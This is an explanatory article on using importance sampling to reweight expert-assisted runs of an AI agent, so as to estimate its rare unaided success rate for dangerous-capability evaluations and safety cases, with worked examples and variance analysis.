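# Estimating an AI agent's unaided success rate by reweighting expert-assisted runs

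## The problem of measuring very rare success, and the kinds of help an expert can give

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how often something happens under one set of conditions using data collected under another. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have long used it for rare events, which take too long to observe directly.

An AI agent may complete a hard task so rarely that an evaluator who runs it a hundred times sees only failures. When an expert helps, for instance with a hint, the agent begins to succeed, but those successes are partly due to the expert. One proposal is to weight each success by the probability of that same run without the help, divided by its probability with the help. The average of these weights over all helped runs, with failures counted as zero, would then estimate how often the agent succeeds alone.

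### Why a success rate matters for safety

Much of the interest in rare success comes from safety decisions. A developer about to release a model may want to argue that it could not carry out a serious cyberattack, for example. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest version of this, the inability argument, which holds that the system is incapable of the dangerous act even with no safeguards in place. They judged that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Testing the claim on a real power grid would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. If the agent fails these tasks, and they are good stand-ins for the real act, the developer has some evidence of inability.

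"Not capable" sounds like a yes-or-no matter. But chance plays a part in what a language model writes, and the same agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) accordingly treats the result of each task in an evaluation as a probability that the model can solve it. That probability can matter even when it is small. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

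1 − (1 − μ)^k,

which evaluators call pass@k. Take μ = 1 in 100,000. A hundred attempts give a 0.1% chance of at least one success, a hundred thousand give 63%, and a million make success nearly certain. An attacker who can tell a working exploit from a broken one needs only one and can throw the failures away. Wide deployment has a similar effect with no attacker involved. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

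If an agent fails a hundred times in a row, its success rate could still be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The difference matters a great deal to someone who can run the agent a few thousand times, because they would probably see at least one success at the first rate and almost certainly none at the second.

Goemans and colleagues kept their threshold for acceptable cyber risk qualitative. They thought that nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative threshold reliably, and that evaluation scores would make one seem more rigorous than it was. This objection is reasonable for the overall risk, which depends on attackers, targets and defences as well as on the agent. But they suggested assigning probabilities to the individual claims inside a safety argument as a direction for further work, and the success rate of one agent on one task is a number of this narrower kind.

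### What plain repetition costs

The direct way to measure μ is to run the agent N times and divide the number of successes by N. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a single success takes 1/μ runs on average, which is a problem when μ is very small. The table shows the consequences for four success rates. Its last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, to a tenth of μ.

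| Success rate μ | Chance that 100 runs show no success | Expected runs to the first success | Runs for a standard error of 10% of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 100,000 | about 10 million |

At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator should expect one success in 100,000 runs on average, but still has a 37% chance of seeing none. Getting a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300,000 runs.

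When every run fails, the estimated success rate is zero. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, so the estimate looks most certain when the data are least informative. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against taking this as proof that the true rate is zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment on problems that a language model had failed to solve in 128 tries. In a fresh batch of 128 tries, the model solved about 19.5% of them. This is unsurprising, because a model with a 1-in-200 chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all 128 tries about half the time.

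Agent evaluations use far fewer than 128 runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave recent models five runs at each capture-the-flag task, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model got ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of hacking ability, scores agents over three tries, with a two-hour limit on each task.

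The reason is cost. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) for each attempt at the corporate network. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model one attempt at each of 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. If every attempt reached those limits, 100,000 attempts at a single problem would cost $30 million and take about 820 years of working time. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but cost the same.

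An evaluator could instead extrapolate from a few runs on each of many tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach because sampling at scale can be prohibitively expensive. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem determine only n moments (summary numbers such as the average and the spread) of the distribution of difficulty across problems. Success over more than n attempts depends on further moments, which have to come from an assumption about the distribution's shape, even if more problems are added. Another approach, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, is to sample only from the original model but keep shifting the budget toward partial outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event.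 Expert help goes further by changing what the agent does.

The success rate μ always describes a model with particular tools and a particular budget. As McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a run may fail because the agent cannot do the task or because it ran out of budget. When they raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, with large differences between models.

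### Tokens, policies and runs

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a next-token probability, which is the probability that the token comes next given all the text so far. To generate text, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that repeatedly prompts the model and passes its commands to the environment. The environment is the system that responds to those commands, such as a command line, a website or a simulated company network. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including the agent's tokens and the environment's replies. The agent's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, given the task and the history so far. The unaided policy, p, is the agent's policy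 when it acts without help, and μ is the probability that a run of p completes the task.

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.09. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, a sequence of ten thousand has a joint probability of about 10^−458, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, usually natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three tokens above, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 add up to −2.41. Natural log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

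Success can be common even when each successful run has a tiny probability, because there may be an enormous number of different successful runs, and μ is the sum of all their probabilities. Nobody can compute that sum by listing the runs, so μ has to be estimated by sampling. Yang and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which already has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens.

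### Importance sampling with a loaded die

Suppose somebody wants to know how often a fair die shows a six but has only a loaded die to throw. The loaded die shows a six half the time, so 600 throws give about 300 sixes. They can correct for this by weighting each throw by its probability under the fair die divided by its probability under the loaded one. For a six, the weight is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The 300 sixes then count as 100, which gives the fair die's correct rate of 100 in 600, or one in six.

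The weights can also exceed one. The same 600 throws give about 60 twos, 60 fours and 300 sixes. Twos and fours are rarer than on a fair die, so each gets a weight of 1/6 divided by 1/10, or 5/3. After weighting, each of the three even faces counts as about 100 throws, so the estimated probability of an even number is 300 out of 600, or one half, which is correct for a fair die.

The loaded die saves work when the event is rare. With a fair die, five sixes in a row turn up once in 7,776 series on average, so 3,200 series of five throws will include no success about two times in three. With the loaded die the chance is 1 in 32, so 3,200 series give about 100 successes. Each success has a weight of (1/3)^5, or 1/243. Adding 100 of these weights and dividing by 3,200 gives 1 in 7,776, the chance with a fair die.

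An agent's run resembles such a series of throws, with tokens in place of faces. The assisted policy, or proposal, with the letter q, is the distribution that the evaluator really draws runs from. The importance weight w of a run is its probability under p divided by its probability under q. For N runs from the assisted policy, the estimate is

μ ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(run) × S(run),

where S(run) is 1 if the run completes the task and 0 if it fails. Failures add nothing to the sum but still count in N. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives this as the classical form of the method, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers it as the remedy for events so rare that a plain estimate would almost certainly be zero.

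### Five ways to help an agent

For an agent, the expert supplies the loading. The expert can do this in several ways, which act on the agent differently.

- The expert puts a hint in the prompt, for example the name of the file that contains the flaw. The agent still writes every token, but the hint shifts its next-token probabilities from the start of the run to the end.
- The expert gives advice during the run. The agent behaves as it would alone until the advice arrives, and its probabilities shift from that point on.
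- The expert writes the opening of a solution, which the agent must continue. The agent's way of choosing tokens stays the same, but it starts from a position that it might hardly ever reach by itself.
- The agent proposes several next actions and the expert chooses one, as in the method known as expert best-of-N. Every action is still the agent's own, but the run leans toward the actions that the expert finds promising.
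- The expert writes some of the actions. At those steps the agent chooses nothing, and afterwards it responds to the results of actions that it might never have taken.

Evaluators already use several of these kinds of help. In a talk about Google DeepMind's tests (*Dangerous Capability Evals*, 2024), the company's Mary Phuong described a human who picks the best of several options for the agent. When that too fails, a human solves the task and the evaluators measure the probability the agent assigns to the human's solution. She hoped to express the help an agent needs as a number of bits, which might change gradually from one model to the next, whereas a benchmark gives only a yes or a no. Højmark and colleagues describe evaluations that start an agent partway through a task, with a human-written solution to the earlier steps.

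Even very slight help can change the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told them only whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many disciplines, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

The assisted success rate, r, is the probability that a run of the assisted policy completes the task. If the help is good, r is large and an evaluator can measure it with a modest number of runs. But a safety argument about an agent acting alone requires μ, the probability of success without help. A high r is compatible with almost any value of μ, since a good enough expert could help even a hopeless agent complete the task. The evaluator therefore needs a way to convert successes obtained with help into an estimate of μ.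 In the die example, the analogous conversion required only the probability of each throw under both dice.

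## How the reweighting works for agent runs, and which kinds of help it can handle

The importance weight is the ratio of a whole run's probability without a hint to its probability with one. Both include the probabilities of the environment's replies, such as a server's, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. But a hint doesn't change these probabilities, so they cancel.

### Why the environment drops out of the weight

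Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the tokens that the agent writes, and let o_t be whatever the environment returns after token x_t, which is usually nothing. Let h_t be the history just before x_t: the task, the agent's earlier tokens and the environment's earlier replies. Without help, the agent writes x_t with probability p(x_t | h_t), where the vertical bar means "given". The environment then returns o_t with probability e(o_t | h_t, x_t). The probability of the run is the product of all these terms, sorted here into the agent's and the environment's:

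p(run) = [p(x₁ | h₁) × … × p(x_T | h_T)] × [e(o₁ | h₁, x₁) × … × e(o_T | h_T, x_T)]

Now put a hint into the agent's context. The agent writes its tokens with different probabilities, q(x_t | h_t). The environment receives the agent's commands but not the hint, so it responds to a given command at a given point just as it did before:

q(run) = [q(x₁ | h₁) × … × q(x_T | h_T)] × [e(o₁ | h₁, x₁) × … × e(o_T | h_T, x_T)]

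Dividing p(run) by q(run) removes the environment's terms and leaves one ratio per token:

w(run) = [p(x₁ | h₁) / q(x₁ | h₁)] × … × [p(x_T | h_T) / q(x_T | h_T)]

The evaluator can compute every one of these ratios from the language model alone. The success rate then follows by multiplying and dividing by q(run):

μ = Σ p(run) × S(run) = Σ q(run) × [p(run) / q(run)] × S(run) = E_q[w × S]

The sums are over all possible runs, and E_q is the average over runs of the assisted policy. Statisticians call this step a change of measure.

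Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used the same identity for off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy from data that another policy produced. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs using Normalized Importance Sampling* (Shelton, 2013) splits the probability of a run into a factor for the world and a factor for the agent. The world's factor may depend on hidden states that nobody records, such as the contents of a server's memory, but it cancels in the ratio between the two policies' probabilities because it does not depend on the policy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for language models in conversations of several turns, where a user takes the place of the environment and again only the model's own ratios remain. The paper presents this as an extension, since its experiments covered single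 questions to models without a separate reasoning stage.

The product includes every token that the agent draws, so private reasoning counts too, even if success depends only on the final answer. But if nothing can undo the success once the task is complete, the evaluator can leave out the ratios for tokens written after that point. At any point in a run, the average of p/q over tokens drawn from q is Σ q × (p/q) = Σ p = 1, so the later ratios do not change the expected result and only add noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, describes a similar method called per-decision importance sampling.

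### An example with three decisions

Suppose an agent completes a task only if it gets three decisions right. A hint that names the file containing the flaw helps greatly with the first decision, somewhat with the second and not at all with the third.

| Decision | Probability unaided | Probability with the hint | Ratio | Log of the ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.025 | −3.69 |
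| Recognise the flaw | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Write a working exploit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | −5.99 |

The agent succeeds alone in one run out of 2,000. With the hint, r is 0.2, and 1,000 runs yield about 200 successes, each with a weight of 0.0025. The weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.0005, which is μ.

Every success has the same weight here because there is only one way to get each decision right. In a real run, each decision spans many tokens that the agent could have written differently, so the weights vary from run to run. How much they vary determines how many runs the method needs, as the next section explains.

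### The conditions

The environment's replies may be random, but the cancellation requires them to have the same probabilities given the same history, with or without the hint. A live website that changes between the hinted runs and the deployment of interest violates this condition, and so does a simulated user who can read the hint. The evaluator must also apply the unaided agent's limits to the hinted runs. If the unaided agent would have two hours, a success in the third hour must count as a failure. A hint also takes up space in the model's context window, and some scaffolds delete old text when the window is full, so the evaluator must score p with the text that the unaided agent would have had in its context.

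The success test must also give the same result for the same run whether or not the agent received a hint. An automatic check for a captured flag does this, but a human grader who knows which runs had help might judge those runs differently.

To compute p, the evaluator must remove the hint from the context and have the model score the same tokens again. If the hint is left in, every ratio equals one and the weighted average is just the assisted success rate. In the example, that is 0.2, which is 400 times too high.

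The last requirement is coverage, which means that the assisted policy must be able to produce every successful run that the unaided policy can. Angell and colleagues state the requirement for all outputs, but Yang and colleagues need it only for outputs in which the event occurs, since failures contribute zero. Suppose the agent in the example has a second way to complete the task, which it finds in one unaided run out of 1,000 but never tries once it has the hint. Its true success rate is then 0.0015, but the weighted average remains 0.0005. Every term in the sum for μ is zero or positive, so missing runs can only lower the expected estimate, which is dangerous in a safety argument because it understates what the agent can do unaided.

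A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a hinted model formally has coverage, although sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens can remove it. Angell and colleagues guarantee coverage by mixing the two models at every token, with a share α of the next-token probability coming from the original model. An evaluator can also mix whole runs, for example by giving no hint in one run out of ten and using the resulting mixture to calculate every run's weight. The mixture gives each run at least a tenth of its unaided probability, so no weight can exceed ten.

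### Several hints for the same task

Experts may write more than one hint. Suppose that hint k goes into a share s_k of the runs, and that q_k(run) is the probability of a run with that hint. The evaluator can weight each run by the hint that it really had:

own-hint weight = p(run) / q_k(run)

For each hint taken separately, the weighted average has the expected value μ, so pooling the hints gives μ as well. Or the evaluator can treat the whole procedure, including the choice of hint, as a single proposal:

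average-hint weight = p(run) / [s₁q₁(run) + s₂q₂(run) + …]

*Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (2015) proves that both kinds of weight are valid, but they differ in variance and in the coverage they require. Own-hint weights require that every hint can produce every successful run, while average-hint weights require only that each successful run can be produced by at least one hint.

For example, suppose an agent can complete a task by two routes, A and B, and follows each in one unaided run out of 1,000, so its unaided success rate μ is 0.002. One hint raises the probability of route A to 0.5 and lowers that of route B to 0.0001. Another hint does the reverse. The evaluator makes 500 runs with each hint. About 500 of the 1,000 runs succeed, nearly all by the route that their hint made more likely, and each of these has an own-hint weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then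 0.001, half the true value. In about one experiment out of ten, a run succeeds by the route that its hint made less likely. That run has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 0.011. The estimates are correct on average, but any single experiment is unlikely to come close to the true value.

With average-hint weights, both routes have a probability of about 0.25 over the whole experiment. Every success has a weight of 0.004, whichever hint the run had, and 500 successes give an estimated success rate of 0.002.

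The general reason is that several hints can lead to the same run. Given the run, the chance that it came from hint k is s_k q_k(run) divided by the sum in the average-hint weight. Averaging the own-hint weights using these chances cancels the q_k and gives exactly the average-hint weight. Own-hint weights therefore have all the variation of average-hint weights, plus some that comes only from which hint led to the run.

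*Improving Population Monte Carlo* (2016) reports a simulation with the same pattern. The target consisted of two bell curves, with one proposal exactly on each. The true answer was 1. Over 200,000 repetitions, weights based on each sample's own proposal usually gave an estimate of about 0.5 but once gave 35,864, and the variance of the estimates was 7,891. Weights based on the average of the two proposals gave exactly 1 every time.

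*Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) states as a theorem that average weights never have higher variance than own-proposal weights when each proposal supplies a fixed number of samples. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) calls the full average the best possible denominator under that sampling scheme. *Variance Analysis of Multiple Importance Sampling Schemes* (Mukerjee and Elvira, 2022) extended some rankings of the less common schemes beyond the two-proposal case. Fixing the number of runs per hint, instead of drawing the hint at random each time, also reduces variance, according to *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019). Average weights also limit the damage from a badly written hint. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) warns that with own-proposal weights, one poor proposal can spoil the pooled estimate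 even if most of the others are efficient.

This method takes more computation because, as *Layered Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2015) points out, every sample needs a score under every proposal. The paper calls the extra computation negligible when proposals are much faster to evaluate than the target, but here the proposals and the target are the same language model, with and without hints. With twenty hints, each successful run needs twenty-one scores, one for each hint and one for no hint. That is probably practical for a short task, since a model can score existing text faster than it can write new text, but less so for runs of millions of tokens.

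Average-hint weights also require the evaluator to fix the list of hints and their shares in advance. If an expert writes each hint after studying the earlier runs, own-hint weights remain unbiased, because each new run has expected value μ whatever came before it. But the proof for average-hint weights no longer applies, because the denominator contains hints whose wording depends on the runs being weighted.

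### Advice during a run

An expert may prefer to watch the agent and give advice when it gets stuck. Nobody can state the probability that the expert would give that specific advice at that moment, but the reweighting doesn't require it.

Let a_t be the expert's advice just before token x_t, which will usually be empty. Suppose that the expert chooses it with some unknown probability g(a_t | h_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}), which depends only on the history and the earlier advice. The probability of a run together with its advice is then a product over all steps of three terms:

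g(a_t | h_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}) × q(x_t | h_t, a₁, …, a_t) × e(o_t | h_t, x_t)

The evaluator weights each token by p(x_t | h_t) / q(x_t | h_t, a₁, …, a_t), using the agent's probability given the advice it had received. Multiplying by these weights replaces every q by the corresponding p:

g(a_t | h_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}) × p(x_t | h_t) × e(o_t | h_t, x_t)

We now sum over everything the expert might have said, starting with the last piece of advice. Only the last g still depends on it, and the probabilities of all possible last pieces of advice add up to 1, so the last g disappears. The same happens with the second-to-last g, and so on back to the start. This leaves the product of p and e over all steps, which is the probability of the run without help. The weighted average is therefore μ, however the expert decided what to say.

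Before the first advice arrives, the agent is acting alone, so the ratios all equal one. If the scaffold later deletes the advice from the context, the ratios equal one again from that point on. Angell and colleagues similarly draw the first tokens of an answer from an altered model and the rest from the original.

The proof fails if the expert looks at what the agent is about to do and then changes it. Suppose an agent makes the right move in 1% of its drafts. The expert accepts a good draft, but deletes a bad one, gives advice and lets the agent try once more. Accepted first drafts contribute 0.01 to the estimate. Second drafts, weighted for the advice, contribute another 0.99 × 0.01, for a total of 0.0199, almost twice the true rate. The estimate is too high because the weights don't account for the deleted drafts, which were part of the sampling procedure. Choosing among N proposed actions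 raises the same problem, and a later section covers it with the experiments on human experts.

Reweighting can give the wrong answer without a record of the advice if the expert can see something that the agent cannot. Suppose the environment hides a file in one of two folders at random, and the agent may open only one. Unaided, it picks each folder half the time, so μ is 0.5. An expert who can see the file names the right folder, and the agent follows this advice nine times out of ten. If the weights use the agent's probabilities given the advice it received, the estimate is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.5, which is correct. The proof above still applies because the advice affects the run only through the agent's tokens. But if the evaluator has lost the record of the advice and uses the assisted agent's average behaviour instead, the weights are all one, because the assisted agent also opened each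 folder half the time over many runs. The estimate is then 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, study errors of this kind. Their example is a physician who prescribes a drug mainly to wealthier patients, who tend to recover better whatever they take. In records that omit wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is. Using synthetic medical data, they show that the bias of ordinary reweighting can be arbitrarily large when the person who acted used information missing from the record. An evaluator should therefore save every word of advice, and average over possible advice only if it depended solely on the recorded history.

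### Hints and text that refers to them

Whether the method can handle a form of help depends mainly on whether anyone can compute q. A hint in the prompt is the easiest case, because the evaluator can use the same model to score the same tokens with and without the hint, if they have access to accurate token probabilities. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as one way to build a proposal, but they changed the model's internal activations instead.

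However, a hinted agent often acknowledges the hint. It might write "As you suggested, I'll start with the login file" before it opens the right file. An agent without the hint has no reason to write "As you suggested", so p is tiny at that point and the weight of the whole run falls to nearly zero, even though the unaided agent could well have opened the same file.

If the hinted agent in the three-decision example uses the phrase in 99% of its runs, the unaided agent uses it in one run out of a million, and the phrase doesn't affect later decisions, then about 200 of 1,000 hinted runs still succeed. About 198 of these contain the phrase and have weights of about 2.5 in a billion. The other two don't contain it and have weights of 0.25, so they supply practically the whole estimate. There is a 13% chance that every successful run contains the phrase, in which case the estimate is about a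 million times too low, even though about 200 successes would look like ample data.

The estimate remains unbiased in theory, because the rare runs without the phrase compensate for the others. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that a proposal can reach the event through text that is highly unnatural for the original model, and so give too little probability to the paths that model would take. Reasoning models are particularly prone to this problem, since they may discuss the hint at length before acting.

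Deleting the phrase afterwards does not help, because the shortened text is no longer what the assisted agent wrote. Its probability under q would be a sum over every longer text that the deletion turns into it. The evaluator can instead change the proposal itself, for example by adding an instruction never to mention the hint. That instruction is part of the help, so the evaluator keeps it in the context when computing q and removes it when computing p. The expert could also word the hint as something the agent might have thought of by itself.

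### Openings and solutions that a human writes

If the expert writes the opening of a solution and the agent continues, the proposal gives that opening a probability of one. After the opening the agent acts as it would alone, so those ratios are all one. Every run has the same weight, p(opening), and the weighted average estimates the probability of a success that begins in this particular way. Successes that begin differently never appear in the sample, so the result is a lower bound:

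μ ≥ p(opening) × P(success | opening)

If the agent would write the opening itself in one run out of 10,000, and completes the task in 30% of the runs that start from it, then its unaided success rate μ is at least 3 in 100,000. The true rate could be far larger, because the bound counts only runs that begin with that exact wording. A 40-token opening that averages one nat of surprisal per token has a probability of e^−40, or about 4 × 10^−18, even if almost every unaided run starts with the same idea in other words. Shorter openings reduce this problem. Bounds from several openings can also be added together, as long as no opening is the beginning of another.

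The opening may include commands and their results. If the evaluator runs the commands again each time, the environment's terms cancel as usual. If the evaluator pastes in results from an earlier session, the bound must also include the probability of getting exactly those results. This probability is one for a program that always returns the same output, but it may be small and unknown for a busy network.

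In the extreme case, the human's opening is the entire solution. This gives the "golden solution" estimate, the last resort in the Google DeepMind tests that Phuong described. It multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the human's actions, given the environment's replies. The product is the contribution of a single successful run to μ. It is a valid lower bound when the environment's replies are deterministic, but usually a very weak one. If the model gives each token of a 500-token solution a typical probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of roughly 10^−48. The same agent might complete the task in half of its attempts by writing other solutions, so a very small golden-solution estimate is not evidence that the agent can't do the task.

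When the expert takes over in the middle of a run and types some of the commands, calculating the weight requires the probability that this person would have written exactly this text at this point, which nobody knows. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) defines the standard problem using data that come with the policies that generated them, but free human writing comes without one. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that an estimate of the policy, made from the data, can be used instead. That could work for a person who repeatedly chooses between a few buttons, but it is hardly realistic for a security expert who writes a forty-line script once.

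A cautious evaluator can set the expert's unknown probability to one. The true probability cannot be higher, so no weight is too large, and the expected estimate is a lower bound on μ. This treats each passage by the expert as a forced opening in the middle of the run, and the bound shrinks in the same way with every token the expert writes.

### Help that changes the environment

An expert might also install a missing library, open a port in a firewall or give the agent an administrator's password that works only because the expert has just created the account. The environment then responds differently to the same command, so its terms no longer cancel. Suppose the agent tries a certain login in half of its runs, with or without help. Without help, the server always refuses the login, so μ is zero. After the expert changes the permissions, the server always accepts it. The agent's token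 probabilities have not changed, so a weight based only on them is one, and the estimate is 0.5. The correct weight is zero, because a run in which the server accepts the login cannot occur in the original environment.

More data cannot correct this error, and the evaluator cannot detect it from the agent's probabilities. Correcting it would require the probability of each reply in the original environment, which is occasionally available. For example, if the expert gives the agent an extra tool, any run that uses the tool would be impossible without it and gets a weight of zero, while the other runs keep their usual weights. If the expert's only change is to add a hint to a file, the evaluator can treat the hint as advice and cut it from the tool's output when scoring p.

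## The ideal proposal, and why expert-guided runs differ from it

A hint can raise an agent's success rate from 0.1% to nearly 100% and still lead to a poor estimate of the unaided rate, μ, because reweighting works well only if the successes with the hint resemble those the agent would have had alone. If the hinted runs have exactly the same distribution as the agent's unaided successes, a single run gives μ exactly.

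### A proposal with no variance

Suppose an evaluator could take all the runs the agent might produce alone, throw away the failures, and draw only from the successes. This distribution is the unaided policy conditioned on success, with the symbol q*:

q*(run) = p(run) × S(run) / μ

The division by μ makes the probabilities add up to one, because the successes have a total probability of μ under p. Every run drawn from q* succeeds, and its importance weight is

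w = p(run) / q*(run) = μ

The evaluator therefore gets exactly μ from any single run. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call q* the zero-variance distribution for this reason. This distribution makes every successful run more likely by the same factor, 1/μ, so the different kinds of success keep their proportions.

The ideal proposal also has a token-by-token form. Let V(h) be the future success probability, meaning the probability that the unaided agent completes the task from history h. By Bayes' rule,

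q*(x_t | h_t) = p(x_t | h_t) × V(h_t, x_t) / V(h_t)

where V(h_t, x_t) is the future success probability just after the agent writes x_t. If the environment is deterministic, multiplying these expressions over a whole run cancels every V except the last, which is 1 for a success, and the first, which is μ. The result is p(run)/μ, as before.

Suppose an agent can do a task by hand or with a tool. Alone, it uses the tool in 1% of its runs and completes the task in 1% of those. In the other 99% it works by hand, which is slow, and completes the task in 1 in 1,100 of those runs. Its success rate is 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.001, and 90% of its successes come from working by hand. V is 0.001 before the agent chooses and 0.01 after it chooses the tool, so the ideal proposal picks the tool with probability 0.01 × 0.01/0.001 = 0.1.

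The tool makes success 11 times as likely, so always using it is the best way to get the task done, and an expert who is trying to help will favour it. But q* uses it in only 10% of runs, because only 10% of the agent's own successes use it. Experts also tend to judge a move by what a competent person could do next, whereas V depends on what this agent would do next, and the agent may be much less capable.

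### Why nobody can sample from it directly

At the first token, V equals μ, so an evaluator who could compute V would not need to sample. Yang and colleagues point out that computing V exactly requires summing over all possible continuations. Learning V from data is also hard because the unaided agent succeeds only once in 1/μ runs on average.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is nevertheless an attempt to learn it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models in *Probabilistic inference in language models via twisted sequential Monte Carlo*. They train a "twist function" that scores partial outputs by how promising they are. A program then generates many outputs in parallel, and at intervals it copies some of the promising ones and drops some of the others. Weights correct for the copying, so a poor twist function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias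 it. But Yang and colleagues note that when the goal is a yes or no, the training depends on examples of success, which are scarce. They tried a variant that looked two tokens ahead instead of learning a score. The repeated copying left only a few distinct openings, and the variant did no better on average than plain repetition.

With an agent, copying a partial run also means copying the state of its environment. That is feasible for a virtual machine but not for a live website.

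Random environments add another obstacle, because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's replies as well as those of the agent's tokens, and a hint can change only the agent's. If a server crash makes half of all runs fail whatever the agent does, no hint can raise r above 0.5. The weights are still valid, but even the best hint leaves some variance.

### How failures and mismatched successes add variance

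Let q_S be the distribution of the assisted policy's successful runs, so that q_S(run) = q(run)/r. For a success, the weight is then

w = (μ/r) × q*(run) / q_S(run)

The factor μ/r is the same for every success. The remaining ratio compares how common this run is among the agent's own successes with how common it is among the helped ones. From this, Yang and colleagues obtain the variance of the estimate after N runs:

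variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here χ² (chi-squared) is the average of (q*/q_S − 1)² over the helped successes. It is zero if helped successes have the same distribution as the agent's own successes, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. For a standard error of 10% of μ, the number of runs the evaluator needs is 100 times the expression in square brackets.

The term (1 − r)/r comes from failed runs, which contribute nothing to the sum. Without help, r equals μ and χ² is zero, so the formula reduces to the one for plain repetition. In the earlier example with three decisions, every success had the same weight and the hint raised the success rate from 0.0005 to 0.2. The term is then 4, and 400 runs are enough for 10% error, compared with about 200,000 without the hint. At r = 0.5 the term is 1, so raising r further saves at most 100 runs.

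The term χ²/r arises because successes have different weights, and it has no upper limit. An expert who raises r from 0.5 to 1 by steering every run down one favourite path may therefore save 100 runs through the higher r but add thousands through a larger χ²/r.

### An expert who prefers the tool

Suppose the expert in the tool example steers 99% of runs to the tool and the other 1% go by hand. With this help, every run succeeds, so r = 1 and failures add no variance. Suppose also that runs by the same route all have the same weight. Then

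χ² = 0.99 × (0.10/0.99 − 1)² + 0.01 × (0.90/0.01 − 1)² ≈ 0.8 + 79.2 = 80

The evaluator needs about 8,000 runs for 10% error, still far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that plain repetition would take. But an evaluator who has seen 100 successes in 100 runs may see no reason to do another 7,900.

Each run with the tool has a weight of about 0.0001, and each run by hand has a weight of 0.09. The estimate from a batch of 100 runs therefore depends almost entirely on how many happened to be done by hand.

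| Runs by hand, out of 100 | Probability | Estimate (true value 0.001) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0010 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0019 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.0028 | 3.2 |

The estimate is correct on average, but in 37% of batches it is a tenth of the true value. In those batches all the weights are identical, so the usual standard error is zero.

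### The blind spot of effective sample size

The last column of the table shows a common check on importance weights. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, computed here over the successful runs:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is 100 for a hundred equal weights, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. A low value is supposed to indicate that the estimate depends on very few runs.

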